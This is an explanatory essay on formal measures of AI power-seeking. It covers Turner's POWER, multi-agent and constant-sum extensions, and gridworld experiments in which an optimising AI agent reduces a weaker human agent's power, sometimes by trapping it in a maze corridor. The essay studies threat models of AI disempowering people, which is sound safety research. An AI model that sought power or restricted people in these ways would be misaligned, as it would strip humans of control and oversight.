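# Measuring the power an agent keeps when other agents optimise against it

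## Measuring one agent's power, and what a second agent changes

AI safety researchers say an agent has power when it could achieve many different goals from its current situation. Money brings power because it helps with almost any goal. A person in handcuffs has little power, since most goals require free hands. Over the past twenty years, researchers have developed ways to measure this, mostly using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The standard measures describe an agent whose world responds to its actions by fixed laws and contains no other agents pursuing goals of their own.

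A human who shares a world with a capable AI system is not in that position. We call the human, or any weaker agent, H, and the AI, or any stronger agent, A. We want to measure how much H can still achieve when A is optimising in the same world, meaning that A picks whatever actions serve its own goal best. This requires a baseline, and the obvious choice is the same world without A. H's retained value is what H can still attain with A optimising, compared with what H could attain without A.

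In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out two practical uses for such a number. It would help people recognise an AI that is amassing power, and keep track of the power they still have, which can erode through many small transfers that each look harmless. Turner (2022) connects these two concerns in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI systems with badly specified objectives would compete with people for limited resources.

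The best-known measure comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, and they conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of any other agents around. The proofs cover only one agent. The paper leaves open whether and when one agent's pursuit of power disempowers the others.

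### States, policies and value

The underlying model is a Markov decision process. A state describes everything relevant about the situation. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A reward function, which here assigns a number to each state, represents one goal the agent might have. For example, the goal of being at the harbour becomes a reward of 1 at the harbour and 0 everywhere else.

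An agent weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that one can read γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. At γ = 0.9, an agent can then expect about ten moves in all. The value of a state s under a reward function R, usually written V*_R(s), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from s onwards if it follows the best policy.

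We can speak of "the best policy" here because, as Littman notes, every Markov decision process has at least one policy that no other policy beats from any starting state. This theorem no longer applies when there is a second agent in the world.

### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues write their measure in capitals, to set it apart from the everyday word. For an agent in state s with discount factor γ,

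POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

where E_R is the average over a reward distribution: a set of goals, with a probability for each.

POWER averages over goals because success at a single goal may reflect luck rather than power. A prisoner who wants only to stay in his cell gets everything he wants, but nobody would call him powerful. Turner and colleagues follow the dispositional view in philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They calculate how well the agent could do at each goal in the distribution, using the best policy for that goal, and then take the mean. An agent with high POWER would therefore do well on average across the goals it might have, even if it actually has one definite goal.

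Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent collects just for being in s. The agent's choices can't change that reward, so it doesn't measure control over the future.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ in front keeps POWER on the same scale as the rewards. A reward of 1 at every step after the present one adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). That is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, so the uncorrected measure would grow without limit as the agent became more patient. Multiplying by the factor brings this sum back to 1. POWER is in effect a weighted average of the agent's future rewards.

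In a small decision tree invented for illustration, a traveller stands at a junction. One road leads to a village, where the traveller stays for good. The other leads to a ferry landing, with one boat to a north island and another to a south island, and the traveller stays for good on either island. The traveller cannot wait at the junction or the landing. The reward of each place is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, as in Turner and colleagues' own illustration. Let γ = 0.9.

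The first goal has rewards of 0.6 at the village, 0.1 at the landing, 0.3 on the north island and 0.9 on the south island. The village road yields 0.6 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The ferry road yields 0.1 at the first step, which counts for 0.09, and 0.9 from the second step onwards, which counts for 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.29. Its total of 7.38 is higher, so a traveller with this goal takes the ferry. After scaling, this goal contributes 7.38/9 = 0.82 to the POWER of the junction, regardless of the reward at the junction itself.

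Averaged over all the goals, the village has POWER 1/2, because the traveller there has one option and a uniform draw has mean 1/2. The landing has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues obtain the same values for a dead end and for a state with two lasting options. At the junction the traveller picks the better of the two roads. If the ferry road is worth z after scaling, the better of z and a uniform draw has mean (1 + z²)/2. The mean of z² is 0.468, so the junction has POWER of about 0.73. As γ approaches 1, this rises to 3/4, the expected best of three draws, because the stop at the landing hardly matters to a patient traveller. As γ approaches 0, it falls to 2/3, because only the next stop counts and the traveller has two to choose from. No state in this world could exceed 5/6, the expected best of all five places, and reaching that value would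 require the traveller to be able to get to any of them in one step and remain there.

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another when it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Taking the ferry road does so here. The agent loses POWER by going to the village because no road leads back. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, therefore loses almost no POWER by making a move it can undo.

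These results depend heavily on the reward distribution. If the traveller's only possible goal is to be in the village, the village has POWER 1 and the landing 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and respond with a relabelling argument. If a distribution favours the village over the landing, swapping the village's rewards with the north island's produces one that favours the landing. Each distribution that favours the village thus has a partner that favours the landing, so across all the relabellings the landing has more POWER at least as often as the village does. That supports the claim that more options usually mean more POWER, as long as "usually" refers to a count of relabelled goals. It does not establish which goals real agents are likely to have.

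Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses no reward distribution, on the ground that a particular human has one set of preferences, not a probability distribution over them. In the resulting order, one state is at least as powerful as another only if the agent can attain at least as much from it under every possible goal. Many pairs of states therefore can't be ranked. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere each have an advantage the other lacks. The village and the landing can't be ranked either, because a traveller who loves the village is better off there. Giving each state a single number requires weighting the goals, and POWER is one way to do that.

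Two cautions apply when using POWER to draw conclusions about real AI systems. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the step from theorems of this kind to the claim that power serves nearly every goal. Turner later added a warning to his site's copy of a post by Stavrianos, whom he had mentored. He wrote that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying a trained system's goals, because reward in training works more like a learning rate for each piece of data. This warning applies to predictions of what a trained A will want. We can still use a reward function to write down what H might want and then ask how much of it H could get.

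### A second agent in the same world

Littman called the view behind the Markov decision process solipsistic. In that view, other agents can only be part of the environment, so they must follow fixed rules. His alternative was the Markov game, in which the next state depends on the actions of all the agents and each agent has its own reward function.

If A does follow a fixed policy, one that does not change when H changes its behaviour, then the old method still works. Write π_A(a_A | s) for the probability that A takes action a_A in state s. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fold A's policy into H's world by averaging over what A might do:

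P_A(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ π_A(a_A | s) · P(s′ | s, a_H, a_A)

The sum runs over A's actions. The left side is the probability that H's action a_H leads from s to s′ when A is present, and P on the right gives the transition probabilities of the shared world. Suppose H pushes a door and A holds it shut three times out of four. For H, this is equivalent to a door with a stiff hinge that opens on one push in four. H again faces a Markov decision process, so a best policy exists and one can calculate H's POWER as before.

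However, changing A's policy changes P_A, and therefore H's POWER. In the traveller's tree, for example, suppose A pilots the ferry and chooses the island.

| What the pilot does | H's POWER at the landing |
|---|---|
| Goes where H wants to go | 2/3 |
| Chooses without regard to H's goal | 1/2 |
| Goes to the island that H likes less | 1/3 |

The last figure is the expected value of the smaller of two uniform draws. The islands, the boats and H's abilities are the same in every row. Even the ranking of H's positions depends on A, because the village's POWER stays at 1/2, which is more than the landing's with a hostile pilot but less than the landing's with a helpful one. At the junction, where H can still avoid the ferry, H's POWER falls from about 0.73 with the helpful pilot to about 0.58 with the hostile one.

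Both the helpful and the hostile pilot have to know what H wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead assume that their AI cannot observe the human's goal, so its policy cannot vary with that goal. A full description of A's behaviour therefore includes what A knows about H as well as what A wants.

An early experiment by Littman gives an idea of how large such differences can be. He trained programs to play two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid. One program used Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, and trained for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. It then won 99.4 per cent of its games against the random opponent and 26.1 per cent against a simple hand-written player. Littman then held its policy fixed and trained a challenger to beat it, and against the challenger it won no games. Part of the reason is that Q-learning looks for policies that always do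 the same thing in the same situation, and in this game a clever defender can block any such attack. But the policy was the same in all three tests, so the differences between the results came from the change of opponent.

Littman concluded that many Markov games have no policy that is best against every opponent. So the best H can do, which V* stood for, is undefined until someone specifies how A behaves. Oberman makes the same point with a model of an AI that can only give advice. The human follows the advice with some probability and otherwise follows their own plan. If that probability is above zero, the set of futures the human can bring about is undefined until the AI's messages are specified.

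### Three ways to specify the stronger agent

One option is to let A and H respond to each other. In a 2021 post, Stavrianos gives the example of a team project in which each member has a goal for the finished product. You get the best possible result if your teammates do everything you want and the worst if they sabotage you, but ordinarily they pursue their own goals, which partly overlap with yours. A best response is the policy that does best against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing policy alone.

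A game can have more than one equilibrium, and H's value can then depend on which one the players reach. For example, H and A might be driving towards each other on a narrow road. If one swerves and the other drives straight on, each is making a best response to the other, but H fares much worse when H is the one who swerves. Stavrianos's definition avoids this ambiguity by taking the players' policies as given, whether or not they form an equilibrium. A player's POWER is then the best expected reward the player can get while the others keep to their policies, averaged over the player's possible goals. (In constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the others' loss, he shows that the players' POWERs add up to the fixed total only at an equilibrium, and to more than that elsewhere.) A commenter on the post objected that this moves much of the difficulty into finding out what the policies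 are. The objection seems right, because nobody knows what policy a future A more capable than H would follow.

Another option is to let A optimise against a fixed H. H first settles on a policy in a world where A is absent or acts at random. A then finds its best response to that policy, and H does not adapt. This suits cases where A learns far faster than H, which is why experimenters have used it in gridworlds, small worlds made of square cells. V* was the value of H's best policy, but the result here is the value of a policy that was best before A began to optimise. That policy may now be a poor one, and H might do better by changing it.

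The remaining option is to assume that A does its worst. H's guaranteed value is the most H can secure whatever A does, and H secures it by choosing the policy with the best result when A picks whatever is most damaging to H. Oberman uses this measure for the human with the adviser and takes what the person could have attained alone as the baseline. The measure requires no knowledge of A's goal, but it treats a well-meaning A exactly like a hostile one. In the discussion under Stavrianos's post, Turner recalls that he too first thought of power among several agents as the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of all the others, but then decided that this was not quite right.

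These specifications lead to different measures, and a figure for H's power means little unless the specification comes with it.

### The three-room example

A second invented world, smaller than the traveller's, lets us try the measures on the same case. H faces three rooms and will enter one. H's favourite room is worth 1, the next 1/2 and the last 0. The six possible rankings of the rooms are equally likely and make up H's reward distribution. Before H moves, A may close one door or leave all three open. H then sees which doors are open and chooses one. Because H makes a single move and has no present reward, there is nothing to discount or subtract, and H's average value can stand in for POWER. Without A, all three doors stay open, so H enters its favourite room under every ranking and its average value is 1.

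## Power when every agent responds to the others

A may choose which of the three doors to close by predicting where H will go, and H may plan around A in turn. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to such situations using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It also proves a theorem about how much power opponents can hold in total.

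### Games with private goals

Turner explained in the comments under the post why the definition takes the other agents' policies as given. The relevant situation for a lone agent is the present state, while for a player in a one-shot game it is whatever the other players are going to do.

At the start of the game, each player gets a random goal, which game theorists call the player's type. Every player knows how likely each combination of goals is but sees only its own goal. The players then act simultaneously, and each gets a reward that depends on its own goal and on everyone's actions. A player's goal can be evidence about the others' goals. For example, if teammates tend to want similar things, one who wants the project done quickly should expect the others to want that too.

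A policy in this game specifies what a player does for each goal it might have, and it may leave the choice to a coin flip. Write σ for the list of everyone's policies and σ_−i for the same list without player i. Let f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i) be the reward player i expects from action a_i when its goal is t_i and the others follow their policies. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E [ max f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_−i) ]

where the maximum runs over player i's actions and the average E over the goals player i might have.

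Player i's own policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so a player's POWER depends on how the others play and not on how well the player itself plays. Stavrianos and Turner illustrate this with a chess game between two beginners. Each plays so badly that the best reply would easily win, so both have the power to win, although only one will.

But neither beginner could find the winning moves. The definition counts every action open to a player, whether or not the player has the skill to choose it. So POWER is an upper limit on what a human facing a capable AI can expect to get, and the human could get far less.

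### The constant-sum theorem

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Stavrianos and Turner proved that in such a game the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

1. Take one player with one particular goal. Its best action earns at least as much as the actions its policy actually picks earn on average, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.
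2. Average over the player's possible goals. The player's POWER is at least the reward that the player actually expects to get.
3. Add up over all players. The sum of the POWERs is at least the sum of the expected rewards, which is c.
4. The two sums are equal only if nobody falls short in step 1, which means that every player picks only best actions for every goal it might have. The policies then form a Nash equilibrium.

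The excess over c is therefore the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own policy. Stavrianos and Turner describe this excess as double counting. Suppose a player loses one point through a mistake. The point still counts towards that player's POWER, because better play would have won it. But since the rewards have a fixed total, the point goes to an opponent and counts towards the opponent's POWER as well.

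The constant-sum condition severely limits private goals. Stavrianos and Turner require the rewards to add up to c for every combination of goals. If only one player's goal changes, the other players' rewards stay the same, so that player's reward must stay the same too. Taken literally, the condition makes each player's goal irrelevant to its reward. The proof still works if the condition covers only the combinations that can occur, and goals can then matter as long as chance selects them jointly. With two players, however, each must then want the exact opposite of the other, so a player who knows its own goal also knows its opponent's. Unless the human has only one possible goal, this excludes the case Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have in mind, in which the AI cannot observe what the human wants. With three or more players, some privacy is possible because a player can know what the others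 want in total without knowing what each one wants.

### Matching pennies and the three rooms

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ, so c is 0. Each player has a single goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

| Policies | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
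| Both show heads half the time, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matcher always shows heads, other player mixes evenly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When both players mix heads and tails evenly, neither can do better than break even, and this is the game's only equilibrium. If the matcher always shows heads while the other player still flips a coin, the other player breaks even but could win every round by showing tails, so its POWER rises to 1. When both always show heads, the matcher wins every round, and the other player could win every round by switching to tails. Each player's POWER is correct given the other's strategy, but they can't both win every round.

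More generally, if the matcher shows heads with probability p and the other player does so with probability q, the matcher's POWER is |2q − 1| and the other player's is |2p − 1|, so each player's POWER measures how predictable the opponent is.

*Beyond Ability* (2026), a study of what individuals and groups can bring about, treats a player as controlling an outcome only if that player can guarantee it. In matching pennies, neither player alone can guarantee a match or a mismatch, although the two together can guarantee either. By that standard, neither player has control, even when their POWERs add up to 2. The two measures differ because POWER assumes that the opponent will keep the same strategy while the player exploits it.

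We can apply the theorem to the three rooms by making A's reward 1 minus H's and letting A know H's ranking. If A leaves all the doors open and H goes to its favourite room, H's POWER is 1. A's POWER is 1/2, because A could have closed the favourite and left H with the second-best room. The sum is 3/2. If A closes the favourite, both POWERs are 1/2 and the sum is 1, as it must be at an equilibrium. A's optimisation has then halved H's POWER without increasing A's own, so an observer who watched only for growth in an AI's POWER would miss the change.

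### Does power become scarce as agents improve?

Stavrianos and Turner draw a broader lesson from the theorem, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They call this power-scarcity, and argue that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop missing opportunities. This would fit Turner's earlier, informal conjecture that most agents will fight over resources once they are advanced enough.

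The theorem supports this only if "smarter" means closer to equilibrium. Suppose the matcher always shows heads and the other player, who has been mixing evenly, notices and switches to always showing tails. The other player now wins every round, which is the best it can do against this opponent. Yet the sum of the POWERs rises from 1 to 2, because the other player has become predictable too and the matcher could now win every round by showing tails. Stavrianos suggested in the comments that improving your play doesn't change your own POWER and lowers your opponents'. The first claim follows from the definition, but this example contradicts the second. If A learns to exploit H's habits, it may acquire exploitable habits of its own, although H would have to notice them to benefit.

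Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the result was obvious, because playing a constant-sum game better leaves the others less room to get what they want. He saw no new insight in the definition or the theorem. Turner found this reaction understandable, but replied that he had expected the POWERs in a constant-sum game to add up to a constant whatever the players did, and had not believed the theorem at first. He also saw value in proving the intuitive conclusion with a notion of power that matches the one for single agents. Shimi thought Turner had first assumed that POWER tracks whether a player will win, when it actually measures how well the player could do if everyone else kept their strategies fixed. Shimi admitted that he had also missed this on first reading, and ended up somewhat more interested.

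The proof needs little more than the fact that a maximum is at least as large as the average, but the quantity behaves in a way that Turner did not expect and Shimi at first overlooked.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, raised what I think is the more serious difficulty. Under this definition, the players' total power rises as they all play worse, yet nobody would say that a zero-sum game goes better for everyone when everyone is incompetent. He suggested measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner answered that forcing a varying total to be constant would be misleading, and that our naive intuitions about power are wrong in this case. Kokotajlo was not persuaded. His worry matters for protecting H, since H's POWER can be high just because A does not yet play well, and that kind of power may vanish as A improves.

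### Players who partly agree

Most real conflicts are not constant-sum. Two countries at war both lose from a famine, and a human and an AI could both benefit from a working power grid. When a reader asked whether power-scarcity holds in games that are not constant-sum, Stavrianos answered that he and Turner conjectured it did, but had proved it only for the constant-sum case.

They also suspected that at the opposite extreme, in games where all players receive the same reward, each player's POWER would be as high as it could be. This can't hold without some further condition. Suppose two friends want to meet. Meeting at a café is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at a station is worth 1/2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If both go to the station, neither can do better by going elsewhere alone, so each has POWER of only 1/2 despite their identical goals.

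In June 2021 Stavrianos published a follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, which tries to measure how far players' interests agree. One candidate was the covariance of their rewards, meaning how much the rewards rise and fall together. But if everyone's policy is free of chance, the rewards don't vary and the covariance is 0, whether the players are friends or enemies. He then turned to a pair of inequalities that hold for any outcome of any game:

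total reward attained ≤ highest total attainable ≤ sum of each player's own best reward

The gap on the left comes from a failure of coordination, since the players could have done better as a group. The gap on the right comes from a conflict of interest, since no outcome gives everyone what they most want. Stavrianos's measure of alignment, α, is the highest attainable total minus the sum of each player's individual best. It is 0 when some outcome is best for everyone, and negative otherwise. In matching pennies the total is always 0 and each player's best is 1, so α = 0 − 2 = −2.

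The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, also scores −2. Stavrianos attributed this to the arbitrary sizes of the rewards he had chosen. He also noted that one very good but very unlikely outcome, such as winning the lottery, can change α drastically. The measure is calculated from the game alone, so it cannot discount outcomes that the players will never reach.

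Rewards have no natural unit either. Halving one player's rewards in matching pennies changes α from −2 to −1 and stops the game from being constant-sum, although neither player has any reason to play differently. Any sum of rewards or POWERs across players, including the one in the theorem, assumes a common scale.

Stavrianos did not claim that α was the right measure, and he listed its connection to power-scarcity as an open question. Turner had earlier raised the underlying problem of how to define alignment, asking what we need to know besides the rewards in a two-player game with two actions each to quantify the players' alignment. These posts therefore don't establish that power becomes scarcer as goals diverge.

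### IMPACT

Stavrianos had meanwhile tried another approach in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (April 2021), which he described as his own unreviewed work. IMPACT measures how much a player's action changes the expected value of some outcome, compared with what one would expect from the player's information alone:

IMPACT = E[outcome | the player's information and action] − E[outcome | the player's information]

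Suppose several people each flip a coin and everyone's reward is the number of heads. A person who flips heads has an IMPACT of +1/2, and one who flips tails has −1/2. If instead everyone wins when the number of heads is odd, each flip has an IMPACT of 0, because the chance of winning is 1/2 whichever way any one coin lands. If a referee flips a coin that everyone can see, and everyone shouts the result and wins on heads, the shouting has no IMPACT. Shouting "heads" coincides with winning only because the referee's coin determines both.

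Stavrianos proved that the variances of the players' IMPACTs add up to at most the variance of the outcome. If the outcome is H's reward, then the more of the reward's variance A's choices account for, the less H's choices can account for. He conjectured that IMPACT roughly corresponds to a change in POWER, but did not prove it. After a comment from Turner, he later suspected that IMPACT resembles the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's winnings according to what each member contributes.

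Stavrianos also wrongly claims in the post that a player's action never has a positive IMPACT on the player's own reward. IMPACT averages to 0 over the actions a player takes, so if some actions have negative IMPACT, others must have positive IMPACT, as heads does in the example above (+1/2).

IMPACT has a more basic defect as a measure of what A does to H. It is 0 for any action that follows with certainty from the player's information. In the three-room example, an A that knows H's ranking and always closes H's favourite room has an IMPACT of 0 on H's reward, even though closing that room halves the reward H could get.

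### Several equilibria

In a two-player constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives H the same value. In other games, H's value can differ between equilibria. For example, the two drivers who meet on a narrow road might each get 1 for driving straight on while the other swerves, 0 for swerving while the other drives on, 1/2 if both swerve, and −2 if they crash. This game has three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | H's POWER | A's POWER | Sum |
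|---|---|---|---|
| H drives on, A swerves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H swerves, A drives on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each drives on with probability 1/5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

H's POWER at equilibrium could therefore be anything from zero to the most possible in the game. The constant-sum pattern also breaks down. If both drivers are committed to driving straight, the best either can do is swerve for 0, so their POWERs add up to 0, less than at any equilibrium. If H then plays better by giving way, A's POWER rises to 1 and H's stays at 0, so total POWER rises without either player losing any.

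Which equilibrium the players reach may depend on who can commit first. In Turner's example, one driver bullies another into swerving by convincingly threatening to tear off his own steering wheel. Turner considers this a real kind of power over other reasoners, but one that the definition does not try to capture. This power could matter a good deal for H, since a more capable A may be better at making its commitments believable.

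The problem is worse when A is indifferent. If A knows H's ranking of the three rooms but doesn't care where H goes, closing the door to H's favourite and leaving every door open are equally good for A. So is any random mixture of the two, which means H's POWER at equilibrium can be any number from 1/2 to 1. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) describes a game with the same problem, in which God chooses between two outcomes and Man has no choice. If God cares for Man at all, Man gets 100, and if God wishes Man ill, Man gets −100. If God is indifferent, there are infinitely many equilibria, and the paper uses the mean of Man's payoffs, which is 0. But that mean depends on how much weight each equilibrium gets, and the game doesn't specify the weights.

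The same difficulty affects other measures that take the agents' behaviour from an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this when measuring how much agents influence their own future. One way to avoid choosing an equilibrium is to fix H's policy first and let only A optimise.

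## Power of an agent whose behaviour is fixed while the other optimises

Harris and the forum user simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, part of a series of posts, defined H's power in this way and measured it on small gridworlds. They justify fixing H's policy by arguing that a powerful AI would learn so quickly that people would seem to stand still to it, just as nature seems to stand still to people because evolution is so slow.

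### Training H first and A second

The procedure has four steps.

1. A picks at random among the moves open to it, each with the same probability. H learns the best policy for this world, separately for each goal it might have.
2. H stops learning and keeps these policies.
3. A learns its best response to each of H's policies, separately for each goal that A might have.
4. Each agent's POWER in a state is the scaled average of the future reward it gets from there, over all the pairs of goals.

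The pairs come from a joint reward distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of goals for H and A. Experimenters can use it to make the two agents' goals identical, unrelated or partly similar.

Write R_H for H's goal, π_H for the policy H learned for that goal, and π_A for A's best response. Then

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E [ V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s) ]

where V_H(s | π_H, π_A) is the total discounted reward H expects from state s under these two policies, and E averages over the pairs of goals. This is the version in the appendix. The equation in the main text subtracts A's reward in s where it should subtract H's. (The slip doesn't affect the results, because every reward in the experiments has the same average.)

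H's POWER is what H gets by continuing to follow π_H, which may no longer be its best policy. A's POWER uses the same formula with the roles swapped, but A's policy is the best available to it because H stays fixed.

A knows exactly how H will behave because it trains against each of H's policies. It is therefore better informed than the AI in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, which cannot observe the human's goal. H, however, learned its policies when A had no goal.

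The procedure avoids the problem of several equilibria, at least on the surface. H's policy is fixed, and when rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range, A almost never has two equally good responses to it. H's value is then a single number.

### A grid of nine cells

The first two-agent world is a three-by-three grid. On every turn, H and A act at the same time, each moving to a neighbouring cell or staying put. They can share a cell, and neither can block the other. Each agent has nine possible positions, so the world has 81 joint states. In each joint state, each agent's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of its rewards in the other states. H's reward therefore depends on both agents' positions.

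When the agents always had the same goal, their POWERs were identical in every state because they received the same rewards at the same moments. H had the most POWER with both agents in the centre, where an agent has the most moves. H's POWER was 0.914 with H in the centre and A in a corner, and 0.921 with the positions reversed. H gained slightly more from A's freedom of movement than from its own, presumably because only A can adapt to the other agent.

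When the agents' goals were unrelated, H's POWER was highest with H in the centre and A in a corner. A's POWER was also highest when A was in the centre, but it hardly changed with H's position. Across the 81 states, the two agents' POWERs had a correlation of about −0.5, so states that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment by default. "Instrumental" refers to a state's value as a means to whatever the agent wants, and "by default" means that the misalignment arose without anyone giving the agents conflicting goals.

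They then asked how similar the goals had to be before the disagreement went away. In their scheme, A gets exactly H's goal with some probability and an unrelated goal otherwise, and that probability equals the correlation between the agents' rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWERs reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, which means A had exactly H's goal in about one case out of five.

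They warn against reading much into the figure of 0.2, because it depends strongly on this way of mixing the goals, and another scheme could give a different threshold. They also call the correlation between rewards a crude measure of alignment, unfit for real applications, because an optimising A cares mostly about its best outcomes. Suppose H and A agree about 99 of a hundred outcomes, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the last outcome is the best for A and the worst for H. The correlation is about 0.94, but A will still steer towards H's worst outcome whenever it can.

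### Where the disagreement comes from

Harris and simonsdsuo found it remarkable that misalignment appeared even though the agents could not touch each other. A single-turn calculation makes this less surprising.

Suppose only the next reward counts, and H has two moves while A has one, two or three. Each combination of moves leads to a different joint state, with a random reward for H and another for A. H learned while A was moving at random, so H picks the move with the higher average reward across A's possible moves. A can predict H's move and picks the response that gives A the highest reward.

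| Moves open to A | H's POWER | A's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

As on the grid, giving A more options raises A's POWER and lowers H's. But H's POWER would be exactly the same if A had kept moving at random. A's rewards are unrelated to H's, so the moves A chooses are, on average, no worse for H than random ones. H loses POWER because it has to choose without knowing where A will end up, so it can only compare its options by their average reward over the places A could go. The more places there are, the closer those averages get, and the less H gains by picking the better option.

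The calculation also explains why H's position doesn't matter to A. A knows what H will do, so it makes no difference how many other things H could have done. Harris and his co-author give essentially the same explanation, that A can exploit H's predictable policy almost perfectly.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, then on a grid where neither agent can block the other, A's position would not affect H's POWER, H's position would not affect A's, and the correlation would be zero. Harris and simonsdsuo say in a footnote that their agents interact through the rewards, because H faces a new set of rewards each time A moves. This makes "unrelated goals" slightly misleading. The goals are statistically independent, but each agent cares a great deal about where the other stands, which two people with unrelated goals in the ordinary sense often would not.

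### The maze, with and without blocking

The larger world is a maze of 31 cells, with corridors, junctions and dead ends, so the two agents have 961 joint states. The agents' goals were unrelated in all these experiments. Harris and simonsdsuo varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could share a cell. When they could not, an agent in a corridor blocked it. The correlations between the two agents' POWERs were as follows.

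| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, so the misalignment appeared in every version of the maze. Blocking weakened it for short-sighted agents but strengthened it for far-sighted ones.

The short-sighted result is easiest to see in two states. H's position is the same in both, but A is beside H in a corridor in one and further away at a junction in the other. When the agents could share cells, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction, where A has more moves. When they could block each other, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, reversing the order. An adjacent A now takes away one of H's moves, which reduces H's POWER by about 6 per cent. H also blocks A, so both agents have less POWER when they are adjacent, and this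 makes their POWERs more closely aligned.

At γ = 0.1 the next reward carries 90 per cent of the weight in POWER, so the single-turn calculation should account for most of H's POWER in the version without blocking. If so, H's POWER there would be about the same if A moved at random, and the −0.54 is weak evidence that an optimising A harms H.

When the agents are far-sighted, A can use its position against H. H's POWER was particularly low when H was in either of two cells of the dead-end corridor at the maze's upper right and A was two steps away from being able to shut it in. A's POWER was highest in exactly those states. In a comment on the first post of the series, Harris added that A values being able to trap H more than actually doing so, because holding H in the corridor would require A to stand at its mouth and give up other options.

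An A with an unrelated goal probably still has reason to trap H because A's rewards depend on both agents' positions. If A can hold H in place, it controls more of the joint state and can choose among more of its own rewards. A real AI might have similar reasons to restrict people if their movements affected its goal, but the experiment builds this dependence in.

H's frozen policy may contribute to the problem. H learned while A moved at random, which seldom blocks a corridor for long. If H had trained against an optimising A, it could have learned to avoid the dead end or leave it sooner. The experiment doesn't separate the harm that A's blocking would do to any H from the harm it does because H wasn't trained against it.

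Harris and simonsdsuo were surprised that the evidence for the blocking option appeared rather abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9. They noticed this while trying different discount factors and did not publish the data. Such a sudden change would matter when extrapolating from short-sighted systems to far-sighted ones, but they saw it in only one corridor of one maze, which is weak evidence that it happens elsewhere.

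The results also don't fit well with a suggestion from the start of the series. Harris had found that as a lone agent's planning horizon grows, its POWER shifts from junctions throughout the maze to a few central cells, and he took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete over the few best places. In the maze without blocking, far-sighted agents disagreed less than short-sighted ones, and with blocking the two kinds disagreed equally. So a longer horizon didn't by itself bring more conflict, although it did give A a new way to gain at H's expense.

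Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs that rest on anecdotal examples. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to present only a handful. They think misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong and would welcome being wrong. They also suggest trying other reward distributions, because real-world rewards are sparser than theirs, with a few outcomes mattering far more than the rest. Varying whether an agent cares about the other's position seems at least as important, because so much of the effect depends on it.

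### How much does H keep?

A correlation shows which states the agents disagree about, but not what share of its value H retains. If H's POWER fell by half in every state, every correlation in the maze would stay the same. A positive correlation also doesn't rule out conflict. Two friends building together in Minecraft may agree about most states of the game, but when one mines a block of gold, the other can't have it.

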